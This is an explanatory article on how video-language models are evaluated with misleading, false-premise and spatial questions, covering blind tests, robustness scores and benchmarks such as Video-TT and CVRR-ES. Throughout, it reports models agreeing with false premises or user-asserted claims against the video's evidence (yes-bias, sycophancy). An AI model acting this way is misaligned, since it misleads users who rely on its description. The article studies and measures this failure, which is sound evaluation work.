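# Misleading and spatial questions about video as tests of multimodal assistants

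## How assistants answer questions about video, and what a stress test adds

A video-language model is a language model that takes video frames as well as text and answers in text. Assistants such as Google's Gemini run on these models, so a user can upload a clip, type a question and get a written reply. Researchers measure how good the replies are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of clips and questions with known answers. It is often unclear how much a benchmark score depends on the video, because a model can also get answers right by using the wording of the question, common sense or the fact that some answers are correct more often than others.

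Misleading questions and spatial questions make the problem easy to see. In one short clip, a golfer drives his club into the ground in frustration. A plain question about it would be what the man does with his club. A misleading question is "Why is the golfer celebrating in the video?", which has a premise the clip contradicts. *How Good is my Video LMM?* (Khattak, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) prints six models' replies to this question. All six explained the celebration, and three attributed it to a hole-in-one. A spatial question would be how many metres the golfer stands from the hole. Failure on this question is harder to notice, because a golfer who has just putted usually stands within a few metres of the hole. A model could answer "three metres" and be roughly right without measuring anything.

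### From clip to answer

The first step is frame sampling, in which software picks a limited number of still frames from the clip and discards the rest. Gemini samples one frame per second by default and may lose detail in fast action at that rate, according to Google's developer documentation. Other set-ups fix the number of frames instead. Khattak and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4V eight frames per clip, whatever its length. That is one frame every 2.8 seconds for their average clip, which lasts 22 seconds, and one every 23 seconds for the longest, which lasts just over three minutes. The model receives nothing from between the sampled frames, so using too few can make a question unanswerable. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos average five minutes or more, and accuracy rose by at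 least five points on 18 of the 30.

Each surviving frame then passes through a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of numerical features. A smaller network converts these features into tokens, the units in which a language model takes in text. Gemini uses 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution setting. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, also merges each pair of consecutive frames at the start of encoding, so two moments share one set of tokens, as *TimeLens* (2025) describes. This compression presumably loses the most detail for small objects and quick movements.

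Finally, the software joins the visual tokens to the question, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. At this stage, the order of the frames is recorded only by the position of their tokens in the sequence and, in many systems, by plain-text time labels such as "10.2 seconds" before each frame's tokens. The labels make the order available to the model, but its answer may not depend on it.

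Camera position is usually missing altogether. Most video-language models handle frames as isolated flat pictures, as Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cambrian-P*, point out, with no record of where the camera stood or which way it pointed. When they trained a model with camera position and orientation as an extra signal, it gained 4.5 to 6.5 points on spatial benchmarks. The properties of the lens matter as well. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

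h = f · H / Z,

where f is the focal length. Double both H and Z and the image does not change. Without the camera's data a model therefore cannot tell a small object nearby from a large one far away, nor a change of distance from a zoom, an ambiguity that *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) treats as a basic obstacle to spatial reasoning from ordinary pictures. People looking at the same frames get round it by knowing roughly how tall a door is. So background knowledge is not always cheating, and that complicates the scoring of spatial questions.

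Since September 2026, some Gemini models have had an alternative to fixed sampling. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a method in which the model itself requests stretches of the clip and can resample an interesting moment at a higher frame rate. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 7%. The method should help with brief events, but it has no obvious benefit for questions about camera position, since the model still loads frames, sound and transcript, and one frame per second remains the default.

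### Formats, grades and baselines

Most video benchmarks use multiple choice. The model receives a question with a list of options, and a program checks the letter it returns. Random guessing among K options is right 1/K of the time, so scores are judged against this chance level. They are also compared with a human baseline, the score of people who watched the same clips, which shows whether the questions can be answered. A model score of 40% is much weaker if people score 97% than if they score 60%.

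Open-ended questions, which have no answer options, are closer to how people talk to an assistant, but the free-text replies have to be graded, usually by a second language model. For the test suite with the golfer example, Khattak and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and asked it to judge the reply right or wrong, score its quality from 1 to 5 and give a reason.

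The same model can score very differently with and without answer options. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash both ways on six benchmarks. On EgoSchema, a set of three-minute first-person clips, it scored 80.6% with options. Without them, one grading model accepted 22.6% of its answers and another accepted 30.2%. The drop is partly due to strict grading, since a reply can be true of the clip and still not match the reference answer, and partly due to losing the help that the options give. To find out when the options help, Piercy and colleagues had video-searching agents gather evidence with the options hidden, then showed them the options only at the final step. Accuracy was within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score in all 18 comparisons, so the options mostly help in choosing an answer and do little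 to guide the search for evidence.

Scores for open-ended answers depend on which model grades them. Identical answers from one agent averaged 68.0 out of 100 under one grading model and 53.3 under another, while repeated runs of the same grader barely differed. Open-ended scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader. Multiple-choice scores can also depend on the grading software. One benchmark's official scoring program gave a run 17.3% because the model had put its answer letters in brackets, while a more tolerant parser gave the same output 50.8%.

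### Shortcuts and the blind test

A shortcut is a pattern that yields the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of questions that a model can answer without the video. Asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful" from the word "decorated". Asked where cooking oil goes, it can pick the wok because the other options are the sink, the floor and the counter. It can also guess that a person descending a cliff relies on a rope and that a cat is grooming itself.

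The standard check is a blind test, which runs the model on the same questions with the video withheld. Two subtractions make the result readable, and *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) sets out both for questions about traffic videos:

- blind score above chance = accuracy without video − 1/K
- vision-blind gap = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

Perception Test and EgoSchema show why it is useful to test a model both with and without the video. In the audit by Piercy and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash had similar scores on the two benchmarks, 82.6% and 80.6%. Without the video, it scored 6 points above chance on Perception Test and almost 28 points above chance on EgoSchema.

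A benchmark's average score can hide even larger differences between its types of question. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) asks questions about clips of dementia care. Without seeing any frames, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question on clinical safety correctly, because medical knowledge was enough, but scored 50% on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately, which is chance for a two-way choice. Of these two types, only the questions about the caregiver's response test whether a model uses the video.

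The problem extends beyond a few careless benchmarks. Song and colleagues tested models on 115 benchmarks, giving them only the options, the question and options, or the answers to other questions in the set. On 35 benchmarks, the best of these attempts came within five points of the score with video, or beat it. But some of the 35 may be there because they are so hard that the model scores near chance even with video, rather than because the text gives away the answers. Song and colleagues note that such low scores are common where the options alone were enough to come within five points.

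Blind scores also include lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues report that text alone is enough to answer 40 to 60% of the questions in common long-video benchmarks. They report 58.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, where chance is 25%. If the model works out a share p of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, then p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.582, and p is about 44%, which is still a large share.

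A blind test cannot show how the model behaves when it has the video. A model that can guess "a rope" without the video may still use the frames when it has them. It may also use them only as a shortcut. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoQA in the Era of LLMs*, describe questions where only one option mentions an object visible in the clip. A model can match that option to the frames while ignoring the question, which widens the vision-blind gap just as understanding would. A high score with a wide gap therefore shows that the video made a difference, but not that the model worked out the answer from the right part of it.

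### Misleading questions and other attacks

Computer scientists have long attacked vision systems by altering pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice. Video can also be altered more crudely. *MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could detect tampering in clips where one second from the middle had been cut, covered with a black rectangle, turned upside down, replaced with other footage or repeated. Text questions can similarly be scrambled or truncated.

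A natural adversarial question is an ordinary, readable sentence that happens to mislead, like the one about the celebrating golfer. The clip is unchanged, and the person asking need not have bad intentions. Khattak and colleagues had in mind users who ask confused questions because they don't know a subject well. Failures on such questions therefore generalize to everyday use more readily than failures on doctored pixels. However, these questions offer less control, because a rewritten question may also be longer or less familiar than the original, and either difference could cause the model to fail.

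### Two studies from 2024

Much of the current work builds on two studies from 2024, whose scores are now out of date. One is the Complex Video Reasoning and Robustness Evaluation Suite (CVRR-ES), the source of the golfer example. Khattak and colleagues had people caption 214 clips, had GPT-3.5 write open-ended questions from the captions, and then repaired or removed the roughly 30% that were bad, which left 2,400 questions in 11 categories. People scored 96.67%, GPT-4V 70.78% and the open model Video-LLaVA 15.92%. The later workshop version, *How Good is my Video-LMM?*, added GPT-4o at 75.03%. On questions about actions that never occur in the clip, Video-LLaVA scored only 5%. It scored 25% on fine-grained actions that do occur, so weak perception explains part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Open models tended to answer "yes" to whatever the question proposed, and Khattak and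 colleagues suspected that their training had included no examples whose correct answer was a denial.

When Xiao and colleagues shuffled the video frames, accuracy hardly changed, even on questions about the order of events. GPT-4o was a partial exception, since shuffling changed its answers four to five times as often as those of other models. When they rephrased questions without changing the meaning, almost every model did worse. Models that they trained and tested without video kept over 70% of the normal score.

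The shuffling result still holds for newer models. Song and colleagues found in 2026 that models given shuffled frames keep a median 96% of their full-video accuracy across 51 benchmarks. Many questions don't depend on frame order, so this doesn't show that models can't use it. Among the benchmarks that claim to test temporal reasoning, seven had resisted all the simpler shortcuts, and shuffling reduced accuracy by at least a quarter on six of them.

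### What "reasons" can mean in a test

Deciding whether a model reasons or matches patterns requires some agreement on what counts as each. The probes above suggest a working definition based on behaviour. For the purposes of a test, a model reasons about a clip to the extent that its answers change when the relevant evidence changes and stay the same when it does not. If the golfer throws his arms up in joy instead of hitting the ground, the answer about his mood should change. If someone rewords the question, or asks why he is celebrating when he is not, the account of what happened should stay the same. A model matches patterns when its answer follows the question's wording or what usually happens, despite contrary evidence in the clip.

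Minimal Video Pairs, a 2025 benchmark on physical events, applies the first half of the definition in its scoring. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), each pair has two similar-looking clips that share one question but have opposite right answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero, and random guessing scores 25% on average. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reported that the best model at the time scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%.

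The definition covers only inputs and outputs, not what happens inside the model. A model could pass by relying on a rich enough stock of visual patterns, and it could fail for more than one reason. For example, if two clips differ only in something that happens between the sampled frames, the model receives the same input twice and fails the pair however well it reasons.

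## Asking the same question in several ways

*Towards Video Thinking Test* (Zhang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Video Thinking Test (Video-TT), which checks how well models understand difficult clips and whether their answers remain correct when the question is worded differently. It uses 1,000 YouTube Shorts, each under 65 seconds long, and asks five questions about the same fact in each clip.

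In one clip, a man in a gray coat taps a player on the head, and the player wears number 8. The five questions take these forms:

- The primary question is open-ended and asks which player's head the man tapped.
- The rephrased question asks the same thing in slightly different words.
- The correctly led question includes an accurate cue, such as the number 8.
- The wrongly led question includes a misleading cue: "Did the man tap the head of the player wearing number 9?"
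- The multiple-choice question has options that mix accurate and misleading cues.

The model can answer no to the wrongly led question, but the question about the celebrating golfer is harder to reject because it assumes the false claim is true.

### How annotators chose the questions

The annotators looked for clips that are hard to follow because of the picture (blur, fast movement, crowded scenes, illusions) or the storytelling (plot twists, montage, hidden edits, a need for outside knowledge). In one clip, a worker tosses a hammer up to a colleague on a ladder, who clamps it between his buttocks. GPT-4o answered that he caught it in his right hand, as people usually would.

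The annotators then tried each question on GPT-4o and two small open models, LLaVA-Video-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They kept the question if any of the three failed "to provide a correct answer in at least one out of three attempts". This could mean that the model missed once or that it missed all three times. Either way, a failure by one of the small models was enough to keep a question that GPT-4o answered correctly every time.

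The person who wrote a primary question also wrote its four variants, using the three models' wrong answers as misleading cues in the wrongly led and multiple-choice versions. For example, a wrongly led question about the hammer could use GPT-4o's answer, "right hand", as its cue. Such a cue is probably more likely to mislead a model than an arbitrary mistake, since at least one model has already given that answer without being led to it.

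Two more annotators checked the work at each stage, and the team dropped any question on which the three disagreed. The team started with 2,338 primary questions and dropped 994 before the last check, which tested whether 80 evenly spaced frames were enough to find the answer. Another 44 questions failed that check. The team published 1,000 of the remaining 1,300 and kept the rest for other uses.

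Zhang, Chew and colleagues tried to rule out errors caused by frame sampling. They gave every model 80 frames, more than one per second. When they varied the number of frames, people kept improving up to 64, while the models levelled off after about eight. Missing frames therefore probably explain few of the models' errors on this benchmark.

### The robustness score

Video-TT's robustness score measures how well a model's correct answers survive the change of wording. The main text defines it as a ratio between videos with all five answers right and videos where "only" the primary answer is right. Read literally, that would leave the fully correct videos out of the denominator. The formula in the supplement to *Towards Video Thinking Test* is clearer:

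robustness = (videos with all five answers right) / (videos with the primary answer right)

GPT-4o answered 36.6% of the primary questions correctly and had a robustness score of 36.0%, so it answered all five forms of the question correctly for about 132 of the 1,000 videos (0.366 × 0.360 ≈ 0.132). People scored 84.3% and 64.4%, so they answered all five correctly for about 543 videos (0.843 × 0.644 ≈ 0.543). They were 2.3 times as likely as GPT-4o to get the primary question right, and about four times as likely to get all five right.

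The robustness score compounds four separate chances to fail, so GPT-4o can score 36% even if it answers most variants correctly. If each variant had the same chance of being answered correctly once the primary answer was right, independently of the others, GPT-4o would need a success rate of about 77% per variant to reach 36% overall, and people would need about 90% to reach 64.4%. The real variants differ in difficulty, so these rates only give a rough sense of scale.

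Scoring each video on all its questions together is useful because averages can hide inconsistency. GPT-4o scored 36.6% on primary questions and 35.4% on rephrased ones. Such similar averages could mean that its answers rarely changed, or that rewording turned many right answers wrong and nearly as many wrong answers right. Only the combined score can distinguish these cases.

Robustness has its own weakness, because it ignores all the videos where the model got the primary question wrong. In a blind test, GPT-4o answered 8.5% of the primary questions correctly, but its robustness was 12.9%, higher than the 10.9% of InternVL-2.5-8B, an open model that received the video. The difference is too small to mean much, since it comes from about 11 videos out of 85 against 22 out of 206. Still, a model without the video should score well below one that has it. Presumably some questions are easy to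 guess in any wording.

*IntentQA* (2026), a study of questions about people's intentions, also found that a text-only model with low accuracy lost about as much accuracy as people did when the questions changed. Consistency is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. The share of videos with all five answers right combines the two, and on that measure blind GPT-4o drops to about 1%, compared with 2% for InternVL.

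Grading adds some noise. The language model Qwen2.5-72B marks each open-ended reply from 0 to 5. The main text counts a reply as correct if it scores above 3, while the supplement counts 3 or higher. A video counts toward robustness only if all five replies are correct, so borderline grades affect robustness more than ordinary accuracy. They can also lower the human score.

### Why leading questions must come in pairs

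The scores on leading questions look contradictory unless read side by side. The figures below are from Zhang, Chew and colleagues, except those in the last column, which are the sum of the two leading scores minus 100.

| | Primary | Led correctly | Led wrongly | Sum − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.3 | 83.9 | 76.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 67.5 | 39.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o without video | 8.5 | 58.9 | 14.7 | −26.4 |
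| InternVL-2.5-8B | 20.6 | 65.7 | 24.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 49.8 | −19.1 |

InternVL-2.5-8B scores nearly as well as GPT-4o on questions that lead toward the correct answer, but its score on questions that lead toward a wrong one suggests that it mostly agrees with whatever answer is proposed. Khattak and colleagues had noticed this tendency, called yes-bias, in open models a year earlier.

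Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the opposite profile. It had the best score of any model on wrongly led questions, ten points above GPT-4o, so a test of only misleading questions would rank it first for resisting suggestion. But it had the worst score of any model with video on correctly led questions. Accurate hints raised its score only 4.5 points above its score on primary questions, while GPT-4o gained 31 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B seems to have a no-bias, meaning that it tends to reject suggestions whether they are true or false.

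Without any frames, GPT-4o got 58.9% of the correctly led questions right, only 8.6 points less than with the video. On wrongly led questions, the video raised its score by 25 points. Correctly led questions on their own are therefore a poor test of whether a model uses the clip, because it can often get them right by agreeing with the hint. They are useful mainly as a check on the wrongly led ones.

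People also scored about eight points lower on misleading questions than on the primary ones. So some susceptibility to a confident false cue is normal, and a model doesn't need a perfect score to match people.

### Telling bias from discernment

With strict yes-or-no questions, the two leading scores are enough to separate a model's bias from its discernment, meaning its ability to tell true suggestions from false ones. Let h be the share of true suggestions the model accepts, and f the share of false suggestions it accepts. Then:

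- discernment = h − f
- overall rate of yes answers = (h + f) / 2, if half the suggestions are true

The score on correctly led questions is h, and the score on wrongly led questions is 1 − f, so discernment equals the sum of the two scores minus 1. A model that always says yes scores 100% and 0%, so its discernment is zero. Discernment is also zero for a model that always says no or answers by coin flip. A model that scores 70% and 30% extracts no more information from the video than one that scores 30% and 70%, since both have zero discernment, although their answers are very different.

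By this measure, people have a discernment of about 60 points on Video-TT and GPT-4o has 7. The other three rows in the table are negative, but for two reasons these scores shouldn't be read literally as worse than a coin toss.

Video-TT's leading questions have open-ended answers. A grader may reject a bare "no" if the reference answer is "No, he tapped number 8", and a model that declines to answer gets both versions of the question wrong. This may explain much of blind GPT-4o's result of −26.

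The other reason is that the annotators took their misleading cues from mistakes that models had actually made. A model that misreads the jersey as a 9 will reject the true suggestion and accept the false one, even if it has no bias towards yes or no. Video-TT draws on such mistakes, so it should contain more cues that match a model's own misreading than a set of random false suggestions would. A low score on wrongly led questions can therefore come from bad perception as well as from a habit of agreeing.

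A stricter approach gives credit only when both answers are right, as Minimal Video Pairs does with its paired clips. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models describe things that are not in the video, includes a similar score, which credits a video only if the model answers every question about it correctly. It also reports a "Yes Percentage Difference". The two numbers together are more informative than either alone, because the strict score shows how often the model failed and the rate of yes answers helps to show why.

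### What selecting for failure does to the scores

Video-TT's annotators removed questions on which people disagreed and kept questions that at least one model failed. Choosing questions that models fail is an efficient way to make a hard test, but it lowers the models' scores, while removing questions on which people disagree raises the human score. The 48-point gap between people and GPT-4o on these 1,000 clips is therefore not an estimate of the gap on questions that users ordinarily ask.

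Selection can also disadvantage the models whose failures shaped the test. A rough check of the published scores shows little sign of this on primary questions. The two small models used as filters scored 20.9% and 21.4%, while three open models of similar size that had no part in the selection scored between 20.6% and 23.0%. The scores may be close because small models fail on many of the same clips.

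On multiple choice, by contrast, the two filter models scored 39.9% and 41.8%, while the other three scored 44.7% to 45.5%. We would expect this gap if the misleading options came partly from the filter models' own mistakes, but there are only five models, and they differ in other ways. GPT-4o was also a filter model and still had the highest score on primary questions, so if being a filter lowered its score, its lead is understated.

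Blind multiple-choice scores are also oddly low. GPT-4o got 15.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 5.3%, whereas random guessing among four options would give 25%. Refusals may account for some of this, but wrong options built from models' natural guesses would also push a guessing model below chance. Subtracting 1/K from a blind score does not work well when the wrong options are designed to attract guesses.

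### Scores of newer models

The models in the original Video-TT study are old, and more recent scores are mostly for small open models and a single kind of question. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 35.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it answers directly, and *Video-FLAIR* (2026) reports 39.3% for the same model. In the original study, the model scored 20.9% on primary questions and 39.9% on multiple choice, so both later figures look like multiple-choice results. They differ by four points even though the model is the same, so the set-up matters, and small differences between papers should not be taken as progress.

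Progress looks slow when models are tested in the same set-up. *Video-FLAIR* reports 39.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.4 points above its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though the same upgrade brought a gain of 25 points on a benchmark of spatial questions. Extra training to teach the newer model when to reason at length raised its score to 41.2%. The leaderboard site Wizwand, in *Temporal and Textual Video Reasoning on Video-TT MC*, lists another small model, Insight-V++, at 46.8% on the multiple-choice questions, level with GPT-4o's original 46.6%.

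None of these sources gives a robustness score, and there seem to be no published Video-TT results for the strongest models of 2026. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), for example, compares Seed1.8 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 20 public video benchmarks, but Video-TT is not among them. Current flagship models may get far more than 13% of the videos right in all five forms.

The nearest substitute is *Video-MME-v2* (2026), which scores related questions as a group, so isolated correct answers count for less. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts scored 90.7. The score combines accuracy with consistency, and the benchmark does not use leading questions, but the results suggest that a strong model from late 2025 was still well short of people at answering sets of related questions correctly.

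### Wrong options written from a model's reasoning

Video-TT turned models' mistakes into misleading options. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CineMME*, started instead from questions that models got right too easily. Their benchmark covers short clips from films and series, and its multiple-choice questions have six options each. In one clip, a Lieutenant Baum gives three reasons why a planet cannot be Earth, and the question is in which order he gives them. The six options are the six possible orders, so a model cannot eliminate any of them by common sense.

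Most questions don't have such a neat set of alternatives, and Liu and colleagues used a loop of models to produce plausible ones. Proprietary models drafted the questions, and small open models tried to answer them. When a small model succeeded, a stronger model received its answer and written reasoning. If the small model had ruled out an option as irrelevant, the stronger model could replace it with one that was relevant but still wrong. The question and the correct answer stayed the same.

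The instructions suggested several ways to write new wrong options, such as reversing cause and effect, changing "sometimes" to "always", or stating something true of the clip that does not answer the question. These also had to match the correct answer in length and tone, which removes another common clue. People then checked that each question had exactly one right answer.

Two rounds of rewriting lowered the accuracy of a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters from 71.24% to 44.64% and then to 24.89%. The accuracy of GLM-4.1V, a smaller open model, fell from 57.08% to 35.19% and then to 11.16%, which is below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. Difficulty alone cannot explain a score below chance, since a model that does not know the answer should still guess correctly about one time in six. Either the new options must have misled the model, or some of them must have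 been right answers themselves.

It seems likely that the loop produced some bad questions as well as difficult ones. After people checked and corrected the questions, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 35.62% on the finished benchmark, almost 11 points more than after the second round, although the settings may have differed. A process that rewards wrong answers from models tends to produce bad questions, because ambiguous questions lower the score just as hard ones do.

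On the finished set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.66% and GPT-5 scored 63.50%, while six graduate volunteers scored 77.64% on a sample of 161 questions. Open models that received only the picture stayed below 37%. The proprietary models may be better, but the gap could also be wider because proprietary models wrote the first drafts and the loop tuned the incorrect answer options against small open models.

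Even after this work, some of Liu and colleagues' questions could be answered without the video. Given only the questions and options, the open-weight model MiMo-v2.5 scored 33.19%, twice the chance level. If it guessed evenly whenever it did not know, it could work out about a fifth of the answers from the text. With picture and sound it scored 54.94%, nearly 22 points higher, so the clips contributed a good deal.

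A simpler way to stop a model from choosing the least implausible option is to remove the right answer. *OmniVCHall*, the benchmark in *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), sometimes replaces it with "All others are wrong", so the model has to reject every description of, say, what a hand is doing to an apple. Other questions have "All others are correct" as an option. In the hardest category, about a third of the questions include an option of this kind. These options must also appear often enough as wrong answers, or a model can do well by picking them whenever they appear.

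## False premises, presupposed and asserted

"How many people stand behind the blue car?" presupposes a blue car, just as the question about the golfer presupposed a celebration. If the clip has no blue car, every number is wrong, and even "none" leaves the user believing that there is one.

A user can also assert the falsehood and ask for agreement, as in "Three people are standing behind the blue car, right?" The model can answer no, but the user has shown which answer they expect. Sycophancy means agreeing with such a claim despite contrary evidence.

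A good answer to the question about the number of people points out that there is no blue car and, if possible, adds something useful, for example that two people are standing behind a red car. A good answer to the user's claim disagrees and describes what the clip shows.

Some false details make no difference to the answer. Suppose someone asks what the man in the blue shirt is holding, and the only man in the clip wears a green shirt and holds a cup. The best reply is "a cup", with a correction about the shirt. The benchmark in *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 41,000 questions about still images, requires a model to refuse when a false premise leaves nothing to answer, but to answer when the image still shows the answer to the main question. Most multiple-choice tests don't let a model both answer and correct the question, because it has to pick a single option.

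### Changing one detail of a sound question

The usual way to build a false-premise question is to take a question with a true premise and change one detail. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Senses Wide Shut* for 500 film clips of one to five minutes. They tested omnimodal models, which take in sound as well as pictures and text. One question is about the color of a woman's dress at the moment when a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The misleading version changes only the shirt's color, from maroon to blue.

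Each clip has two questions about visuals and two about sound. In each pair, one question has a true premise and the other a false one, which might change a delicate string melody to a loud drumbeat. Every question has six options, of which four are possible answers, such as dress colors, one states that the question's visual detail is incorrect, and one states that its audio detail is incorrect. For example, the right option is "red" if the question describes the shirt as maroon, but if it describes the shirt as blue, the right option is that the visual detail is incorrect.

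The true version is a control because it uses the same clip, query and options. A model that picks "the visual detail is incorrect" for both versions is not basing its answer on the shirt. A language model generated the questions from machine-made captions. Nguyen and colleagues then checked all 2,000 questions against the clips and corrected 63.

Premises also differ in what a model has to check. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, sort premises about images into thirteen types at three levels:

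- Perceptual premises concern what is directly visible: whether something exists, its appearance, its number, its state, written text and the meaning of symbols.
- Cognitive premises concern spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions and the type of scene.
- Reasoning premises concern logical relations and common sense.

The premise that there is a blue car is perceptual, since it concerns whether an object exists. If the car is there but everyone stands in front of it, the question "What are the people behind the car wearing?" has a false spatial premise, which belongs to the cognitive level.

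Li and colleagues fully automated the construction of their benchmark. One model finds a premise of a given type in an image and writes a caption based on it, and another writes a question that contains either that premise or a false replacement. The true premises serve as controls, so the benchmark's scores are more informative than a count of false premises caught.

The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct for 84.0% of the premises it labeled false and 70.9% of those it labeled true. The study also reports a "coverage" of 75.9%. Its formula for coverage doesn't match its description, but the three figures are consistent if coverage is ordinary accuracy and half of the premises are false. Under those assumptions, the model identified about 64% of the false premises and wrongly rejected about 12% of the true ones. LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, identified only about 31% of the false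 premises but wrongly rejected only about 7% of the true ones.

All four off-the-shelf models did best on reasoning premises, which are supposed to be the most advanced. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.3% on these, 77.7% on perceptual premises and 71.2% on cognitive ones. Reasoning premises are likely easier because a premise that violates common sense sounds wrong even without the image. If so, the reasoning level depends less on the image than the other two do, and testing the models without images could check this.

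### When the question does not apply to the video

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broad benchmark of how trustworthy video models are, includes a misleading task with 386 multiple-choice questions that have false premises. The correct option is that the question does not apply to the video. The 19 models tested averaged 32.7%, lower than on any of the other three kinds of question in the same part of the benchmark. The means below are calculated from the published scores.

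| Question about | Items | Mean of 19 models (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 50 | 59.6 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| Counting | 50 | 58.4 | 28.0 | 80.0 |
| Attributes | 48 | 40.7 | 10.4 | 75.0 |
| Objects | 47 | 26.9 | 6.4 | 63.8 |
| Written text | 99 | 18.7 | 5.1 | 38.4 |
| Actions | 48 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 47.9 |
| Order of events and changes | 44 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 43.2 |

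The questions have at most six options, so random guessing would be right at least one time in six. Mean accuracy is slightly below that level for actions and well below it for events. The models must therefore have chosen the options based on the false premise more often than random guessing would.

GPT-4o correctly answered 81.2% of VMDT's difficult ordinary questions about objects but caught only 6.4% of the false premises about objects. Weak object recognition can hardly explain a gap this large.

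Spatial questions have the highest mean, which is surprising because models usually find them hard. The clips may be part of the reason. The spatial and counting questions use CLEVRER, computer-generated videos of simple objects colliding, while the questions about objects, attributes and actions use real clips of people. It is presumably easier to notice that something is missing from a scene with a few plain shapes.

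The spatial scores also have by far the widest range, from 2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 98% for the open model InternVL2.5-78B. Much of this range may come from how readily each model picks the option saying that the question does not apply. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B rejected 94% of the false spatial premises but answered only 27.1% of the ordinary spatial questions correctly. A model that is usually wrong about where things are seems unlikely to recognize nearly every false claim about their location.

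Potter and colleagues selected the ordinary and misleading questions separately, so the two sets are not paired. The scores therefore do not measure how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B would also reject the same spatial question with a true premise.

The question selection also makes the task harder than ordinary use. Potter and colleagues favored questions whose false premises most hurt the performance of three older open models, and those three models score 0% in every category of the final set.

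### Catching a false premise in a film clip

Nguyen and colleagues used film clips to test models, pairing each false premise with a matching true one. Seven of the eight open models they tested each caught at most 16.2% of the false visual premises, but correctly answered between 56.6% and 75.4% of the visual questions with true premises.

These numbers alone do not show that the models missed the false detail. The woman's dress is red whatever color the man's shirt is, so someone who noticed the mistake might still choose "red" as the most helpful option. The instructions tell the model to answer with a letter and don't explain that a false premise takes priority over a correct answer.

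Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the visual description in the question was accurate, allowing only "true" or "false" as answers. The models therefore had to judge the description, and their answers can be used to calculate discernment, or how well a model tells true descriptions from false ones. The table gives the results for visual premises for five of the nine models.

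| | Sound question answered (%) | False premise caught (%) | True description accepted (%) | False description rejected (%) | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 6.6 | 76.6 | 32.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 16.0 | 95.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 16.2 | 95.8 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 94.0 | – | – | – |

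Qwen2.5-Omni accepted almost every description, true or false. Across the eight open models, discernment ranged from 0.2 to 21.2 points, and only Qwen3-Omni scored above nine. Most of these models could barely tell a true description from one with a single wrong detail, even when the question specified what to check. A lenient reading of the question may explain a little of this, since it also asks whether the scene appears in the clip, and most of a scene described with the wrong shirt color does appear there.

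When Nguyen and colleagues asked for a one- or two-sentence explanation with each verdict, the share of false visual descriptions that Qwen2.5-Omni rejected rose from 5.8% to 92.2%. But it now accepted only 17.6% of the true ones, so its discernment rose to just 9.8 points. Results for the false descriptions alone would have made the problem look almost solved. With explanations, the eight models' overall accuracy on vision and sound together was between 51.4% and 55.2%, where chance is 50%.

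The explanations were sometimes wrong too. According to the language model that graded the responses, a third of all those from MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave a correct verdict but a wrong explanation.

Video length is not the main reason models miss false premises. Nguyen and colleagues cut each video to the ten seconds containing the answer, which should also give the model a much denser set of frames. None of the eight open models gained as much as five points at catching false visual premises. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved from 56.6% to 77.2% on visual questions without false premises, but the share of false premises it caught fell from 9.0% to 5.4%.

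The models did even worse with sound. Four of the open models never chose the option that the audio detail was incorrect. That option was always last. Shuffling the order raised the score of one of the four, Video-SALMONN-2, from zero to 15.9%, so a score of zero partly reflects the option's position. Audio premises are also more abstract. They often describe the style or mood of music, which could be harder to check than the color of a shirt.

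### Whether the model registers the mismatch

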